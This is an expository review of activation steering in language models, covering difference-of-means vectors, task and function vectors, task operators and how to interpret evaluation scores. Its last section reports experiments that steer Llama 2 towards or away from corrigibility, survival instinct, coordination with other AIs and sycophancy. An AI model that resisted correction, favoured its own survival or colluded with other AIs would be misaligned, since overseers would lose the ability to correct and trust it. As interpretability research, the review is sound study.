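# Evaluating activation steering by injecting vectors into a language model's intermediate layers

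## How a vector is injected and what can be measured

Activation steering is a family of methods for changing what a language model writes by altering the numbers it computes while it runs. These methods leave the model's weights, the numbers learned during training, unchanged. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares steering with two older ways of adapting a model, fine-tuning and prompting. Fine-tuning changes the weights, prompting changes the input, and steering changes the intermediate results between input and output. Most steering methods add one vector, a fixed list of numbers, at one chosen point in the computation.

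*Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) describes an early demonstration in which such a vector was computed from the words "Love" and "Hate" and added while a model continued the sentence "I hate you because". The model produced an insult without the vector and "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever" with it.

To evaluate a vector, researchers run a model on the same inputs with and without injecting the vector (putting it into the running model) and measure how the outputs differ. A single striking completion is weak evidence because somebody picked it. Some researchers want to control a model's tone, honesty or refusals. Others use injection as an experiment to find out what a model's internal states do. Both groups run similar tests, but they need different things from the results.

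### From tokens to next-token probabilities

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes how a transformer, the standard language model architecture, generates text. A tokenizer splits the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a number. The model looks up a vector for each number, and a stack of layers transforms these vectors, mixing in information from earlier tokens. An output layer then turns the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The model selects the next token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A forward pass is one run from input to probabilities.

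The list of numbers that the model holds for one token at one layer is a hidden state, or activation. In Llama 2-7B-Chat, the model Braun steers, there are 32 layers and each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. Layers do not start afresh. Each one reads the current hidden state and adds its own contribution to it, so that, in the notation of Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*,

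h(layer ℓ) = h(layer ℓ − 1) + block ℓ applied to h(layer ℓ − 1).

This running sum is the residual stream. Injection is possible because a vector added at layer 13 becomes part of the sum that layer 14 and every later layer take as input. The vector also affects later tokens, because the layers carry information forward from earlier tokens.

### Where the vector comes from

The commonest recipe is a difference of means. The researcher collects texts that show a behaviour and texts that do not, records the hidden states at one layer, and subtracts the averages:

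v = h̄(positive) − h̄(negative).

Braun's myopia vector is a typical example. A prompt offers a choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars after a week. Braun adds the letter of the impatient answer to one copy of the prompt and the letter of the patient answer to another, then records the hidden state at that letter in each copy. The vector is the average difference over 250 such pairs. Rimsky and colleagues introduced this method, called Contrastive Activation Addition. The "Love" minus "Hate" vector applies the same idea to a single pair. Subtraction removes what the two sides share but keeps any systematic difference between them, so the impatient answer has to be sometimes A and sometimes B to keep the difference between the letters out of the vector.

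Two "difference of means" vectors for the same behaviour can be quite different, depending on which text and token supply the hidden states. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) varied only this source and kept the injection procedure fixed on three models. Vectors read from the last token of a prompt that requested a behaviour, before the model had answered, succeeded in 48% of cases on average. Vectors averaged over answers that already displayed the behaviour succeeded in 20%. On Gemma-2-9B-IT, one of the three models, subtracting the hidden state of a matched prompt with the request removed raised the success of averaged vectors to 86%, compared with 60% when ordinary negative examples were subtracted.

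A second kind of vector comes from in-context learning, in which a model infers a task from examples in the prompt and performs it without any change to its weights. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) gives the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model can complete with "Yellow". Hendel and colleagues run a model on the examples followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum →", so that the real query doesn't affect the hidden state they copy. They copy the hidden state of the last arrow at an intermediate layer, call it a task vector, and inject it into a prompt without examples to see whether the model still does the task. The term is ambiguous because Ilharco and colleagues had coined it for a direction in weight space, which changes the model itself, and Hendel and colleagues knowingly reuse it for hidden states.

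Two more sources of vectors are tools for interpreting models. A linear probe, defined below, is a classifier with one weight per coordinate of the hidden state, and those weights form a vector that a researcher can inject. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild hidden states from a large dictionary of features, with only a few active at a time. Each feature has a direction that can also serve as a steering vector. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found in *AxBench*, a benchmark of steering methods, that such features steered worse than a plain difference of means. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used supervision to choose and label the features and came close to the benchmark's reference score for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute than updating all the weights. This suggests the earlier result was at least partly due to how the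 features were selected. Researchers can also find a vector without recorded states, by optimising it until the model produces the desired text.

### Addition and replacement

There are two basic operations. Addition keeps the hidden state h and shifts it:

h′ = h + αv,

where α is the steering strength. Replacement discards the hidden state and puts another in its place:

h′ = θ.

Steering vectors normally go in by addition. Hendel and colleagues use replacement for their task vectors, overwriting the hidden state of the final arrow.

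A toy model with three numbers per hidden state makes the arithmetic visible. Let h = (1, 0, 2), v = (0.5, −1, 0) and α = 2. Then αv = (1, −2, 0) and

h′ = (1, 0, 2) + (1, −2, 0) = (2, −2, 2).

Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, and the output layer uses the first coordinate as the first token's logit and the second coordinate as the second token's logit. Before injection, the logits are 1 and 0, and softmax gives the first token a probability of e¹/(e¹ + e⁰) ≈ 0.73. After injection, they are 2 and −2, and the probability is about 0.98. Replacing h with θ = (2, −2, 0) would give the same probability but would also change the third coordinate from 2 to 0, losing anything it encoded about the rest of the text.

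Researchers usually inject the vector well before the output layer. The later layers then transform the change, and may amplify it, turn it towards other tokens or largely cancel it. Researchers therefore have to run the model with the vector injected to measure its effect on the output, because they cannot calculate that effect from the vector alone.

Projection steering lies between the two operations, overwriting only the component of the hidden state along v. For a unit vector v and a target value T, the formula is h′ = h + (T − v·h)v. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compares projection with addition on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using prompts with conflicting instructions, such as to write JSON and to write plain text. At matched sizes the two methods did almost equally well, with success rates peaking at 0.522 for projection and 0.530 for addition. Projection mainly helped keep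 the text coherent at extreme strengths.

### Layer, position and strength

The same vector can look powerful or useless depending on the settings, so an evaluator has to report them.

The injection layer is the setting most likely to produce a false negative. Turner and colleagues injected a "weddings" vector at different layers of GPT-2-XL. It already worked at the first layer and was strongest at layer 6, where more than 90% of completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without the vector. The effect weakened at later layers. Billa tested Gemma-2-2B on short completions such as sums and capital cities, and found that injection had no effect at the middle layer, a common default, and worked only at late layers. However, a vector for refusing requests did work at the middle layer of another small model. No single layer suits every vector, so failure at one layer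 is poor evidence that the vector is bad.

Experimenters also choose which tokens to add the vector to. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, tried four common options, building the vector the same way each time, and looked for the strength at which most outputs became corrupted or incoherent.

| Tokens that receive the vector | Limit on Gemma-2B-IT | Limit on Llama2-7B-Chat |
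|---|---:|---:|
| Every prompt token | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| Every generated token | 50 | 80 |
| Every token, prompt and generated | 3 | 3 |

A strength of 10 therefore has a mild effect in two of these set-ups and ruins the output in the other two. The outputs had at most 32 tokens, and the strength limit for generated tokens might well be lower in longer text.

The phrase "during generation" is also imprecise, because it doesn't specify whether the first generated token is steered. The model produces that token from the hidden state of the last prompt token. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (2026), which steers models towards occupational roles, starts injecting only after the prompt, so the first generated token is unsteered. This hardly matters when the output is a paragraph, but if the score depended on a single answer letter, the same schedule would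 show no effect for any vector. Braun, who scores answer letters, injects at every generation step, including the one that produces the letter.

*VERS* (2026) adds its vector at fewer tokens than any row of the table. It is designed for models that write out their reasoning before answering, and it adds the vector only at paragraph breaks in that reasoning. On the smallest model, it does so only from the 256th generated token onwards. Most methods that cover several tokens use the same strength for all of them, but *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) computes a separate strength for each token, aiming to reproduce a prompt's effect on the hidden states.

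Strength is the hardest setting to compare across papers, because the length of the added vector is α times the length of v, and conventions for the length of v differ. *Steering Awareness* (2025) leaves its vectors at the length that averaging produces. Wu and colleagues scale theirs to length one, then multiply by a steering factor and by the largest activation of the concept in their data. *VERS* scales the added vector relative to the current hidden state, so that α = 1 adds a vector of the same length as the state. In the toy example above, h and αv both have length √5, so its α of 2 would be an α of 1 in *VERS*.

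The most useful figure to report is the length of the injected vector relative to the typical length of a hidden state at that layer, because the strength setting alone can be very misleading. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes an initial sweep that added a unit-length vector at strengths from 5 to 40. Even the largest push was only 8.6% of the median hidden-state length at the injected layer. The sweep produced no orderly response, but a null result at that size would not rule out an effect at larger ones.

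The reported score also depends on how the evaluator chose the settings. Ye and colleagues search over layers and strengths and report the best score, which they acknowledge may overstate what one preselected setting would achieve. Wu and colleagues choose the steering factor using half of their test instructions and score it on the other half. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* uses a selection rule fixed before the results were known.

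### Reading hidden states without changing them

A linear probe is a classifier trained to predict a label from hidden states. For a yes-or-no label, it computes a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates, w·h + b, and converts it to a probability between 0 and 1. The researcher records hidden states from labelled texts, fits w and b to predict the labels, and checks the accuracy on texts not used for fitting. The probe does not affect the model's run. High accuracy shows that the label is decodable, meaning it can be recovered from the hidden states, but does not show whether the model uses it. In the toy model, a probe could predict a label perfectly from the third coordinate, even though changing that coordinate would not change either token's probability.

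The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own output layer to an intermediate hidden state, skipping the remaining layers, and lists the tokens that score highest at that point. Billa scores each layer by the share of prompts for which the correct next token ranks first. In Gemma-2-2B that share was zero up to layer 15 for all five types of completion tested, which is consistent with the failure of injection at the middle layer. Like a probe, the lens does not change the model's run or its output. Researchers use it here to decide where to inject, and the injection is a separate experiment.

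### Four questions that need separate answers

Testing whether behaviour changes as intended requires a comparison with the unsteered model and, ideally, with a random vector of the same size, since any sufficiently large disturbance will change the output somehow. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* includes both comparisons, as well as a run in which an ordinary prompt assigns the role and another that combines the prompt and the vector. The prompt-only run matters to anyone who wants to control the model's behaviour, because a vector that does no better than a sentence of instructions has limited practical use.

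An average effect doesn't show how many inputs a vector changes, or in which direction. A mean rise of 0.1 in the probability of the desired answer could come from a rise of 0.1 on every input, or from a rise of 0.4 on half of them and a fall of 0.2 on the rest. Braun's thesis starts from this problem. Earlier work by Tan and colleagues had found that vectors with a positive average effect had the opposite of the intended effect on a sizeable share of inputs. Such inputs are called anti-steerable, and finding them requires a per-input analysis.

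Gao and colleagues describe a common pattern in which the target concept appears more often as steering strength increases, reaches a peak and then becomes rarer, while the share of corrupted outputs climbs throughout. Steering can also do damage that is less obvious than gibberish. Ostermann and colleagues point out that a model's internal representations of different concepts overlap, so a vector meant for one attribute may shift another that nobody was measuring.

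It is much harder to establish whether the change reveals how the model normally works, and success on the other three counts does not settle it. Ostermann and colleagues warn that changing a behaviour does not mean one has captured the reasoning behind it. In the toy model, adding 1 to the first coordinate makes the first token more likely, however the model ordinarily arrives at that token. An injected vector might restore a state that the model reaches by itself, or it might produce the same words through a process that the model never uses, and the output can look identical in both cases.

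## Task vectors: can an injected vector replace the examples in a prompt?

In-context learning offers a way to measure how well an injected vector works. A model performs a task when the prompt contains examples and mostly fails without them, so researchers can remove the examples, inject a vector and measure how much of the lost accuracy returns. Two groups ran this experiment independently in 2023 and recovered much of the lost accuracy on simple tasks. Later studies found kinds of tasks on which a single vector fails, and gave a more complicated account of what the vector contains.

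### Copying the hidden state at the arrow

Hendel and colleagues set out to test whether in-context learning happens in two stages. In the first, the model condenses the examples S into a vector θ. In the second, it applies θ to the query x without consulting the examples again:

T([S, x]) = f(x; θ), with θ = A(S).

Here T is the whole model, A is the set of layers that produce θ, and f is the set of layers that use it. The transformer architecture does not require this split, because every layer can attend to both the examples and the query.

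The dummy-query procedure described earlier prevents θ from depending on the real query, because θ is the arrow's state after layer L in a run with the dummy in its place. Another method, blocking attention to the query, worked poorly. The run that receives θ at the same layer contains only the real query and an arrow, such as "Corn →", so any information about the task has to come from the vector.

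The layer L can be chosen freely, so they swept over the layers on a development set and kept the most accurate one. Accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer in models of different sizes. This would be expected, because at an early layer the arrow's representation does not yet contain much information from the examples, and at a late layer replacing it erases information about the query when few layers are left to recover it.

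The test covered 18 tasks in four groups: algorithmic (give the next letter), translation (French to English), linguistic (singular to plural) and factual (country to capital). Every answer was a single token. Across seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, the vector kept about 80–90% of the accuracy the models had with examples in the prompt. The same prompts without the vector gave only 10–20%. Ding, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos*, reran the 18 tasks on five of these models, with similar results. Average accuracy was 12.5% with no examples, 75.8% with a task vector and 90.8% with 15 examples, so the vector closed about 81% of the gap.

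In an ordinary prompt, the later layers might still use the examples directly. Hendel and colleagues tested this by leaving examples of one task in the prompt and injecting the vector for another task at the last arrow. When the examples turned verbs into the past tense and the vector was for turning them into "-ing" forms, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. In two other pairs of tasks, the model performed the injected task 77% and 78% of the time. The test slightly favors the vector, because overwriting the activation at the arrow also deletes any information gathered there about the first task. But the later layers could still have recovered that task from the examples, and they usually didn't.

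The vectors for each task were also fairly stable across different examples and dummy queries. Among the 50 vectors computed per task in LLaMA 7B, those for the same task lay closer together than those for different tasks.

### Function vectors and the causal indirect effect

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) built their vector from the outputs of attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each layer has many heads working in parallel, and each adds its output to the residual stream. Todd's group wanted to know which heads carry information about the task.

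They used prompts with scrambled answers to find out. Take the antonym prompt "hot → cold, up → down, dark →". Shuffling the answers gives "hot → down, up → cold, dark →", which has the same words and format but no rule to infer. For each head a, they first computed ā, its average output at the last token over intact prompts for the task. They then ran the model on a shuffled prompt p̃, replaced that one head's output with ā, and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer y:

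CIE(a) = P(y | p̃, with a set to ā) − P(y | p̃).

CIE stands for causal indirect effect. If the model gives "light" a probability of 0.05 after the shuffled prompt and 0.12 once the head's output is replaced, the head's CIE is 0.07. Researchers call this kind of substitution between runs activation patching.

Averaging the effect over prompts and tasks ranks the heads. In GPT-J, a model with 448 heads, Todd and colleagues kept the top 10, and in Llama 2 70B they kept 100 of 5,120. The function vector for a task is the sum of the selected heads' average outputs:

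v = Σ ā, summed over the selected heads.

The same heads are used for every task, and only their average outputs change. To test the vector, the experimenters added it to the last token's hidden state about a third of the way through the model, at layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J and layer 26 of 80 in Llama 2 70B. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and English–French translation.

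| Model and injected vector | Shuffled examples | No examples |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-J, none | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-J, average hidden state | 79.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-J, function vector | 90.8% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, none | 52.3% | 8.2% |
| Llama 2 70B, function vector | 96.5% | 83.8% |

The second row shows how much the choice of test prompts can affect the result. Adding the average hidden state of the last token appears to work on shuffled prompts but fails almost completely on prompts with no examples. A shuffled prompt still shows the format and the kind of word that counts as an answer, so the vector needs to supply less information.

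The row also seems inconsistent with the task-vector results, since a task vector is a hidden state from much the same place. In the rerun by Ding and colleagues, task vectors reached 72.4% on GPT-J. The tasks differ, but two differences in settings probably matter more. Task vectors replace the hidden state instead of adding to it, and they are injected at the best layer found by a sweep. On antonyms alone, adding the average state at layer 12 gave 24.3%.

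Function vectors also worked in prompts that look nothing like a list of examples. Todd and colleagues put a word into ordinary sentences, added the antonym vector at the last token of the prompt and at each generated token, and checked whether the antonym appeared within five tokens. For "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", the rate rose from 0.3% to 67.7%. Across five such sentences, it rose from at most 2.7% to between 46% and 68%. The English–French vector sometimes also made GPT-J continue in French after translating the requested word.

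Two results count against the simpler explanation that the vector just makes certain words more likely. A vector that raised the probability of every capital city, for example, would score well on the capitals task without representing the relation between a country and its capital. First, injection stopped working at late layers, where a direct push towards certain words should still have an effect. Second, the function vector was passed through the model's output layer to get a probability for every token, and a new vector was optimised to reproduce only the top 100 probabilities. The new vector matched those probabilities closely but mostly failed as a function vector. Accuracy fell from 48.2% to 4.8% on antonyms and from 70.5% to 5.7% on capitalising words. Capital cities were the exception, at 58.1% against 83.2% for the original, as one would expect if a list of likely cities accounts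 for much of the original vector's effect on that task. *Steerable but Not Decodable* examines this further with the logit lens, as a later section describes.

Some function vectors can be combined by addition and subtraction. To get a vector for "name the capital of the last country in the list", the same group took the vector for copying the last item, added the one for naming the capital of the first, and subtracted the one for copying the first. GPT-J scored 60% with this sum, 15% with a function vector extracted directly for the task, and 32% with ten examples in the prompt. This method is unreliable, though. On translating the last word into French, GPT-J scored 6% with the sum and 45% with ten examples.

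### In-context vectors

Liu and colleagues proposed a third method, the in-context vector, in the same year. *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (Xiong, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the method takes the principal directions of the hidden states that demonstrations produce, meaning the directions along which those states vary most. It then adds the same intervention at every token position, and does so in every layer. Task and function vectors are injected at only one layer and, in the basic test, at one token.

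This makes in-context vectors closer to ordinary steering vectors, and they do poorly on tests built for the other two methods. Xiong and colleagues compared all three on four recent models. On translation, word-form and letter-case tasks, the accuracy of in-context vectors stayed close to that of a prompt with no examples, even when the steering strength was tuned on the first two. They suspect this is because the method pushes every position the same way, although different positions do different jobs. Ding and colleagues also found that in-context vectors gave accuracy near the no-examples level on Idefics2, a model that takes images as well as text.

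These failures show that a ranking of vector methods depends heavily on which output the evaluator scores. In-context vectors could still be useful, because Liu and colleagues presented their method as a way to make in-context learning more controllable, and exact-match scoring of one-word answers gives no credit for a change in tone or style.

### A task vector as a single demonstration

The 2023 papers showed that one vector could trigger a task but did not explain how the model forms it or what it contains. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) proposed that a task vector acts like one extra demonstration that blends those in the original prompt. They proved that such blends arise in a simplified transformer with linear attention, trained on regression problems. They also traced which tokens influence which in a real language model, and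 found that the last arrow token in the prompt drew on all the example answers at layer 12, just before layer 13, the best layer for injection.

If they are right, a task vector should have the weaknesses of a single example. Represent the blended example as an input vector a and an output vector b. In the simplified model, a prediction for a new input x is then

ŷ = Wx, with W = baᵀ, so that ŷ = (a·x)b.

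Every prediction is a multiple of b, so the input can change only the prediction's size and sign. Such a W is a rank-one matrix.

Some tasks run in both directions, such as "change the case of this letter", where "a" becomes "A" and "B" becomes "b". For these, the rank-one matrix W must send x to y and y back to x. Both x and y are then multiples of b, so y = cx for some number c. Applying W to y gives cy, which must equal x, so c² = 1. The only two-way tasks a rank-one matrix can perform are therefore copying (y = x) and negation (y = −x).

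Dong and colleagues tested the prediction on Llama-7B with ten examples per prompt, first in each direction separately and then with both directions mixed.

| Task | Vector, forward | Vector, backward | Vector, mixed | Examples, mixed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lower case and upper case | 91% | 99% | 55% | 100% |
| Present tense and "-ing" form | 95% | 97% | 41% | 80% |
| Singular and plural | 78% | 89% | 51% | 76% |
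| English and French | 84% | 70% | 35% | 54% |

In the letter task, the model with the vector tended to produce the right letter in the wrong case, which is about what we would expect if it were guessing the direction. With the vector, accuracy was still 98% on copying. On antonyms, which might be regarded as a kind of negation, it was 73%, compared with 83% with examples. The upper-case row is the clearest evidence because the model did the mixed task perfectly with examples, whereas in the French row it struggled even with them.

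The proof concerns a much simpler network than Llama-7B, so the match is only suggestive. A real model applies many nonlinear layers after the injection, and nobody has shown that the rank-one limit still holds with those layers. The comparison with a single example is also imperfect, because a task vector does better than an average real example. On the 18 older tasks, Ding and colleagues measured 64.3% with one example and 75.8% with a task vector. This may be because a blend of several examples is more typical of the task than any one of them. The 2026 conference version of *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* suggests something similar when it calls task vectors "representative demonstrations".

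If one vector acts as one demonstration, several should do better. Dong and colleagues therefore took prompts that still contained a few examples and replaced the hidden state at every arrow, each with a vector from a different set of examples. On the two-way tasks in Llama-13B, this raised accuracy by only one to two points over injection at the last arrow alone, which leaves most of the problem unsolved. With four visible examples, accuracy was 67.2% without injection, 70.4% with one vector and 72.5% with one at every arrow. This version also needs examples in the prompt, so it no longer tests whether vectors can replace them.

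Other evidence suggests that a model may not represent a task in one place. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained small transformers from scratch on synthetic problems such as linear regression. A vector copied into a run without examples gave a mean squared error of about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for random predictions, but it still did worse than the examples. Task vectors appeared only with certain prompt formats and were less distinct in deeper models, apparently because the information was spread across layers. Adding a term to the training objective that rewarded good performance after injection made the task vectors much stronger. A failed injection can therefore mean that the task information is spread out or is somewhere the experimenter did not look.

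### How separate examples add up

The function vectors of 2023 were averages over many prompts, so they don't show how any one prompt produces its vector. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, computed each vector from a single prompt by summing the outputs of the selected heads at the last token. They added the vector to the hidden state in a prompt without examples and scored it by its best accuracy over a sweep of layers and strengths.

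They then isolated each example's contribution. By masking attention so that the last token could read only example i and the query, they obtained a vector vᵢ for that example alone. A weighted sum,

v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ,

came close to the vector for the full prompt. The weights belonged to positions in the prompt and stayed the same for a whole batch of prompts. The average cosine similarity between the sum and the true vector was at least 0.925, where 1 means the same direction. Similar directions do not guarantee similar effects, so they injected the sum as well, and it recovered most of the accuracy of the true vector.

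This agrees with the idea of a blended demonstration, though the examples don't all contribute equally. Some are ambiguous. If a task changes some words and leaves others as they are, an example with an unchanged word is also compatible with plain copying. Wang and colleagues built prompts with two ambiguous examples for each unambiguous one and found that the selected heads paid more attention to the unambiguous ones. When they cut the connections between examples, this preference weakened but remained. So the examples' contributions do add up, but the weight of each depends partly on the other examples.

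Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, decomposed task vectors into features from a sparse autoencoder. Feeding a task vector from Gemma-1 2B directly into the autoencoder produced many features, most of them irrelevant, and weakened the vector's effect. They instead searched for a small set of features that kept the effect when injected, measured as the fall in loss (the penalty for giving the right answer a low probability) on prompts without examples. This removed 50–80% of the active features and weakened the effect only slightly. Many of the remaining features had a recognisable function. For instance, an antonym feature was active on "and" in "hot and cold", just before the antonym. Injecting a single feature mostly helped with one task or a group of related tasks, though translations into English shared a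 general feature and needed a second one for the language. A task vector can therefore combine features that several tasks share.

### Task operators

A fixed vector makes the same addition whatever the query is. Xiong and colleagues argue that examples do not act this way, and they start from an identity that holds for every attention head. A head's output u is a weighted average of vectors from the tokens it can read, with weights that sum to one. Split those tokens into the examples and everything else, and let w be the total weight on everything else. Then

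u = wu′ + b,

where u′ is the output the head would give if it ignored the examples at that moment, and b is the part it takes from them. If a head puts 30% of its weight on the examples, w is 0.7. Adding examples thus does two things to a head. It shrinks what the head had gathered from the query, and it adds something new.

The identity is exact for any one input. A task operator approximates it by averaging w and b over multiple prompts (32 in the main tests) and storing the averages for every head and layer. Each fixed part of the prompt template has its own values, while the words of the query share one set and the generated tokens share another. To use the operator, the experimenter runs the model without examples, multiplies each head's output by its w and adds its b. Because w multiplies the head's current output, the change depends on the query.

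The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. GSM8K is a set of math word problems, and the model writes out its reasoning before answering them.

| Task | No examples | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator | Eight examples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Translation | 0.0% | 49.2% | 36.7% | 67.2% | 68.8% |
| Upper case | 0.0% | 94.5% | 98.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Reverse | 0.0% | 9.4% | 21.1% | 60.2% | 67.2% |
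| Deduplicate | 0.0% | 9.4% | 57.0% | 65.6% | 76.6% |
| GSM8K | 58.8% | 73.7% | 63.6% | 78.6% | 90.8% |

Fixed vectors do well when the task is a simple mapping and badly when the answer depends on the order or repetition of items in the input. The function vector still scored 57% on removing duplicates with one model, but 16% or less with the other three.

The operator also reproduces the examples' shortcomings, which is more impressive than its high scores because a general boost to performance would not do this. On some reasoning tests where examples did not help the Llama models, the operator did not help much either. On Llama3.1-8B, averaging over more prompts moved the operator's accuracy closer to that of the examples, raising it from 19.5% to 28.1% on removing duplicates and lowering it from 56.3% to 51.6% on reversing.

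Part of the advantage comes from where the operator acts. On Qwen3-4B, restricting it to the fixed words of the template left upper case at 100% but cut reversing from 39.1% to 7.8%. Keeping only the multiplication or only the addition at those positions brought all five non-reasoning tasks to zero. The two parts of this operator therefore depend on each other, though addition alone can work in other methods: an ordinary function vector scored 94.5% on upper case in the same model. A task operator is also much larger than a vector, with a scale and an added vector for every head at many positions. Its success is evidence that the effect of examples can be stored and replayed, but not that it fits into one vector.

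### How to read accuracy after injection

A high score shows that the vector is enough to make this model perform the task at that layer and strength, but not that the examples ordinarily work through the same vector. Ding and colleagues trained two vectors on labelled answers and added them to the input embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up before its first layer. The trained vectors averaged 91.5% on the 18 original tasks, slightly more than prompting with 15 examples. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* reports that trained task vectors beat extracted ones and work at arbitrary layers. Because trained vectors are fitted to the answers, their accuracy alone is little evidence of what a model does with examples. Accuracy is stronger evidence when the vectors are extracted, but testing whether they recreate the model's natural hidden states requires separate control experiments.

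The model can also already do most of the tasks. "Corn →" doesn't show that the questioner wants a colour, so the model fails for lack of instructions, and the vector only has to indicate which existing ability to use. Ding and colleagues saw something similar with questions about images. Before any injection, the first token of the correct answer often ranked first among the task's possible answers, but the model almost never produced it. Injecting just one of their two vectors was enough to make the model answer. Part of the gain in such tests therefore comes from getting the model to answer in the expected form.

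*Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Choi and Sohn, 2026) tested eight classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and let the model choose only among the permitted labels, which removes much of that easy gain. LLaMA-3.1-8B averaged 63.5% without examples and 82.7% with 30 of them. Task vectors reached 70.8% and function vectors 66.8%, closing about 38% and 17% of the gap. In the rerun on 18 tasks with open-ended answers, they closed 81% and 46%. The tasks and models differ, so the drop can't all be attributed to the answer format, but it is a good reason to distrust the larger numbers as a general estimate.

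Accuracy also ignores everything except the top answer. Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 with examples and 0.51 with a vector. Both count as correct. Kwon and colleagues propose comparing the full distributions over the labels:

d = average over queries of KL(P with examples ‖ P with vector),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Vectors with a lower d generally had higher accuracy, with most correlations stronger than 0.6 in size. The measure needs no correct labels, which is convenient. But it compares outputs, and a close match can come from a very different process. Their own method shows this nicely. It fits a linear map that predicts how examples would change the final hidden state and applies the correction after the last layer. That got LLaMA-3.1-8B to 75.5%, the best of the methods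 they compared, even though no layers remained in which the vector could trigger anything.

Injected vectors also do worse when the answer is longer. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, tested function and task vectors on sentences such as "I do not call customer service often". Vectors for picking out the negating word reached about 90% in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B. Vectors for marking the part of the sentence that the negation covers reached between 0% and 50%. Length can't be the only obstacle, because the effect in GPT-J was slight even when the answer was just the last word of that part. Task vectors generally did better than function vectors, particularly at later layers. Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that replacement can overwrite what earlier layers computed, whereas addition leaves it in place.

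*Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that existing methods also often fail to carry over to regression, where the model has to infer a numerical function from examples. For the broadest survey of tasks so far, *One Task Vector is not Enough* (2026), Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina assembled 3,096 tasks with 30 examples each and tested Llama-3-8B on them. Injection again worked best at an intermediate layer, around the 15th, but success varied a lot with the type of task, and complex tasks relied on several vectors for different subtasks.

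Finally, some headline figures leave out the queries that the model gets wrong even with examples. Todd and colleagues scored only queries that the model answered correctly with ten examples, so the 57.5% for GPT-J is the share of those correct answers that the vector preserves. This filter is a sensible way to compare a vector with the examples it replaces, and they report similar results without it, but it matters more when the model is bad at the task. In the negation study, which used the same filter, Qwen3-4B identified the last word correctly in only 32.6% of sentences with ten examples. A vector that scored 50% on the sentences the model got right would preserve correct answers on about 16% of the full test set.

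## Tests that measure the probability of fixed answers

Researchers can use accuracy to score a task such as naming a capital city, but not a behaviour such as flattering the user or accepting correction, which has no correct answer. Researchers who steer such behaviours therefore often write two answers in advance, one that matches the behaviour and one that doesn't, and measure how injection changes the model's probability of choosing each. These tests take little compute and give exact numbers. They have also produced some of the best evidence that steering vectors are unreliable, although researchers disagree about how far the results apply to ordinary text.

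### The multiple-choice test

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023; often cited as Rimsky and colleagues) introduced contrastive activation addition, the difference-of-means method described earlier. It tested seven behaviours, including corrigibility, which is the willingness to let people correct or change the model. A typical corrigibility question asks whether the model agrees to use more slang and less formal language, with option A for yes and option B for no.

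Each vector came from between 290 questions (for corrigibility) and 1,000 (for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear). The two copies of a question differ only in the final letter. To check whether the state at that letter also contains information about the behaviour, Panickssery and colleagues projected the recorded states onto two dimensions. In early layers, the states clustered only by letter. From about a third of the way through the model, they also clustered by behaviour, and for refusal in Llama 2 7B Chat this change happened abruptly between layers 9 and 10. When the model continued writing after one of the letters, it typically justified that answer.

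They took 50 new questions per behaviour in the same format, added the vector at every position after the question, and averaged the probability of the matching letter. A steering strength of −1 subtracts the vector. They tried every layer and found the largest effects around layer 13 in the 7B model and at layer 14 or 15 in the 13B model. They chose the layer using the same 50 questions they used for the scores, which may inflate the scores a little. But the effect peaked at nearly the same layer for all seven behaviours, so luck can't have contributed much. A vector taken from layer 13 also worked when added at nearby layers, and it worked better at some earlier ones, but its effect dropped steeply around layer 17.

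These are the results for Llama 2 7B Chat at layer 13.

| Behaviour | Strength −1 | No steering | Strength +1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Corrigibility | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Hallucination | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Myopic reward | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Sycophancy | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Refusal | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Survival instinct | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.62 |

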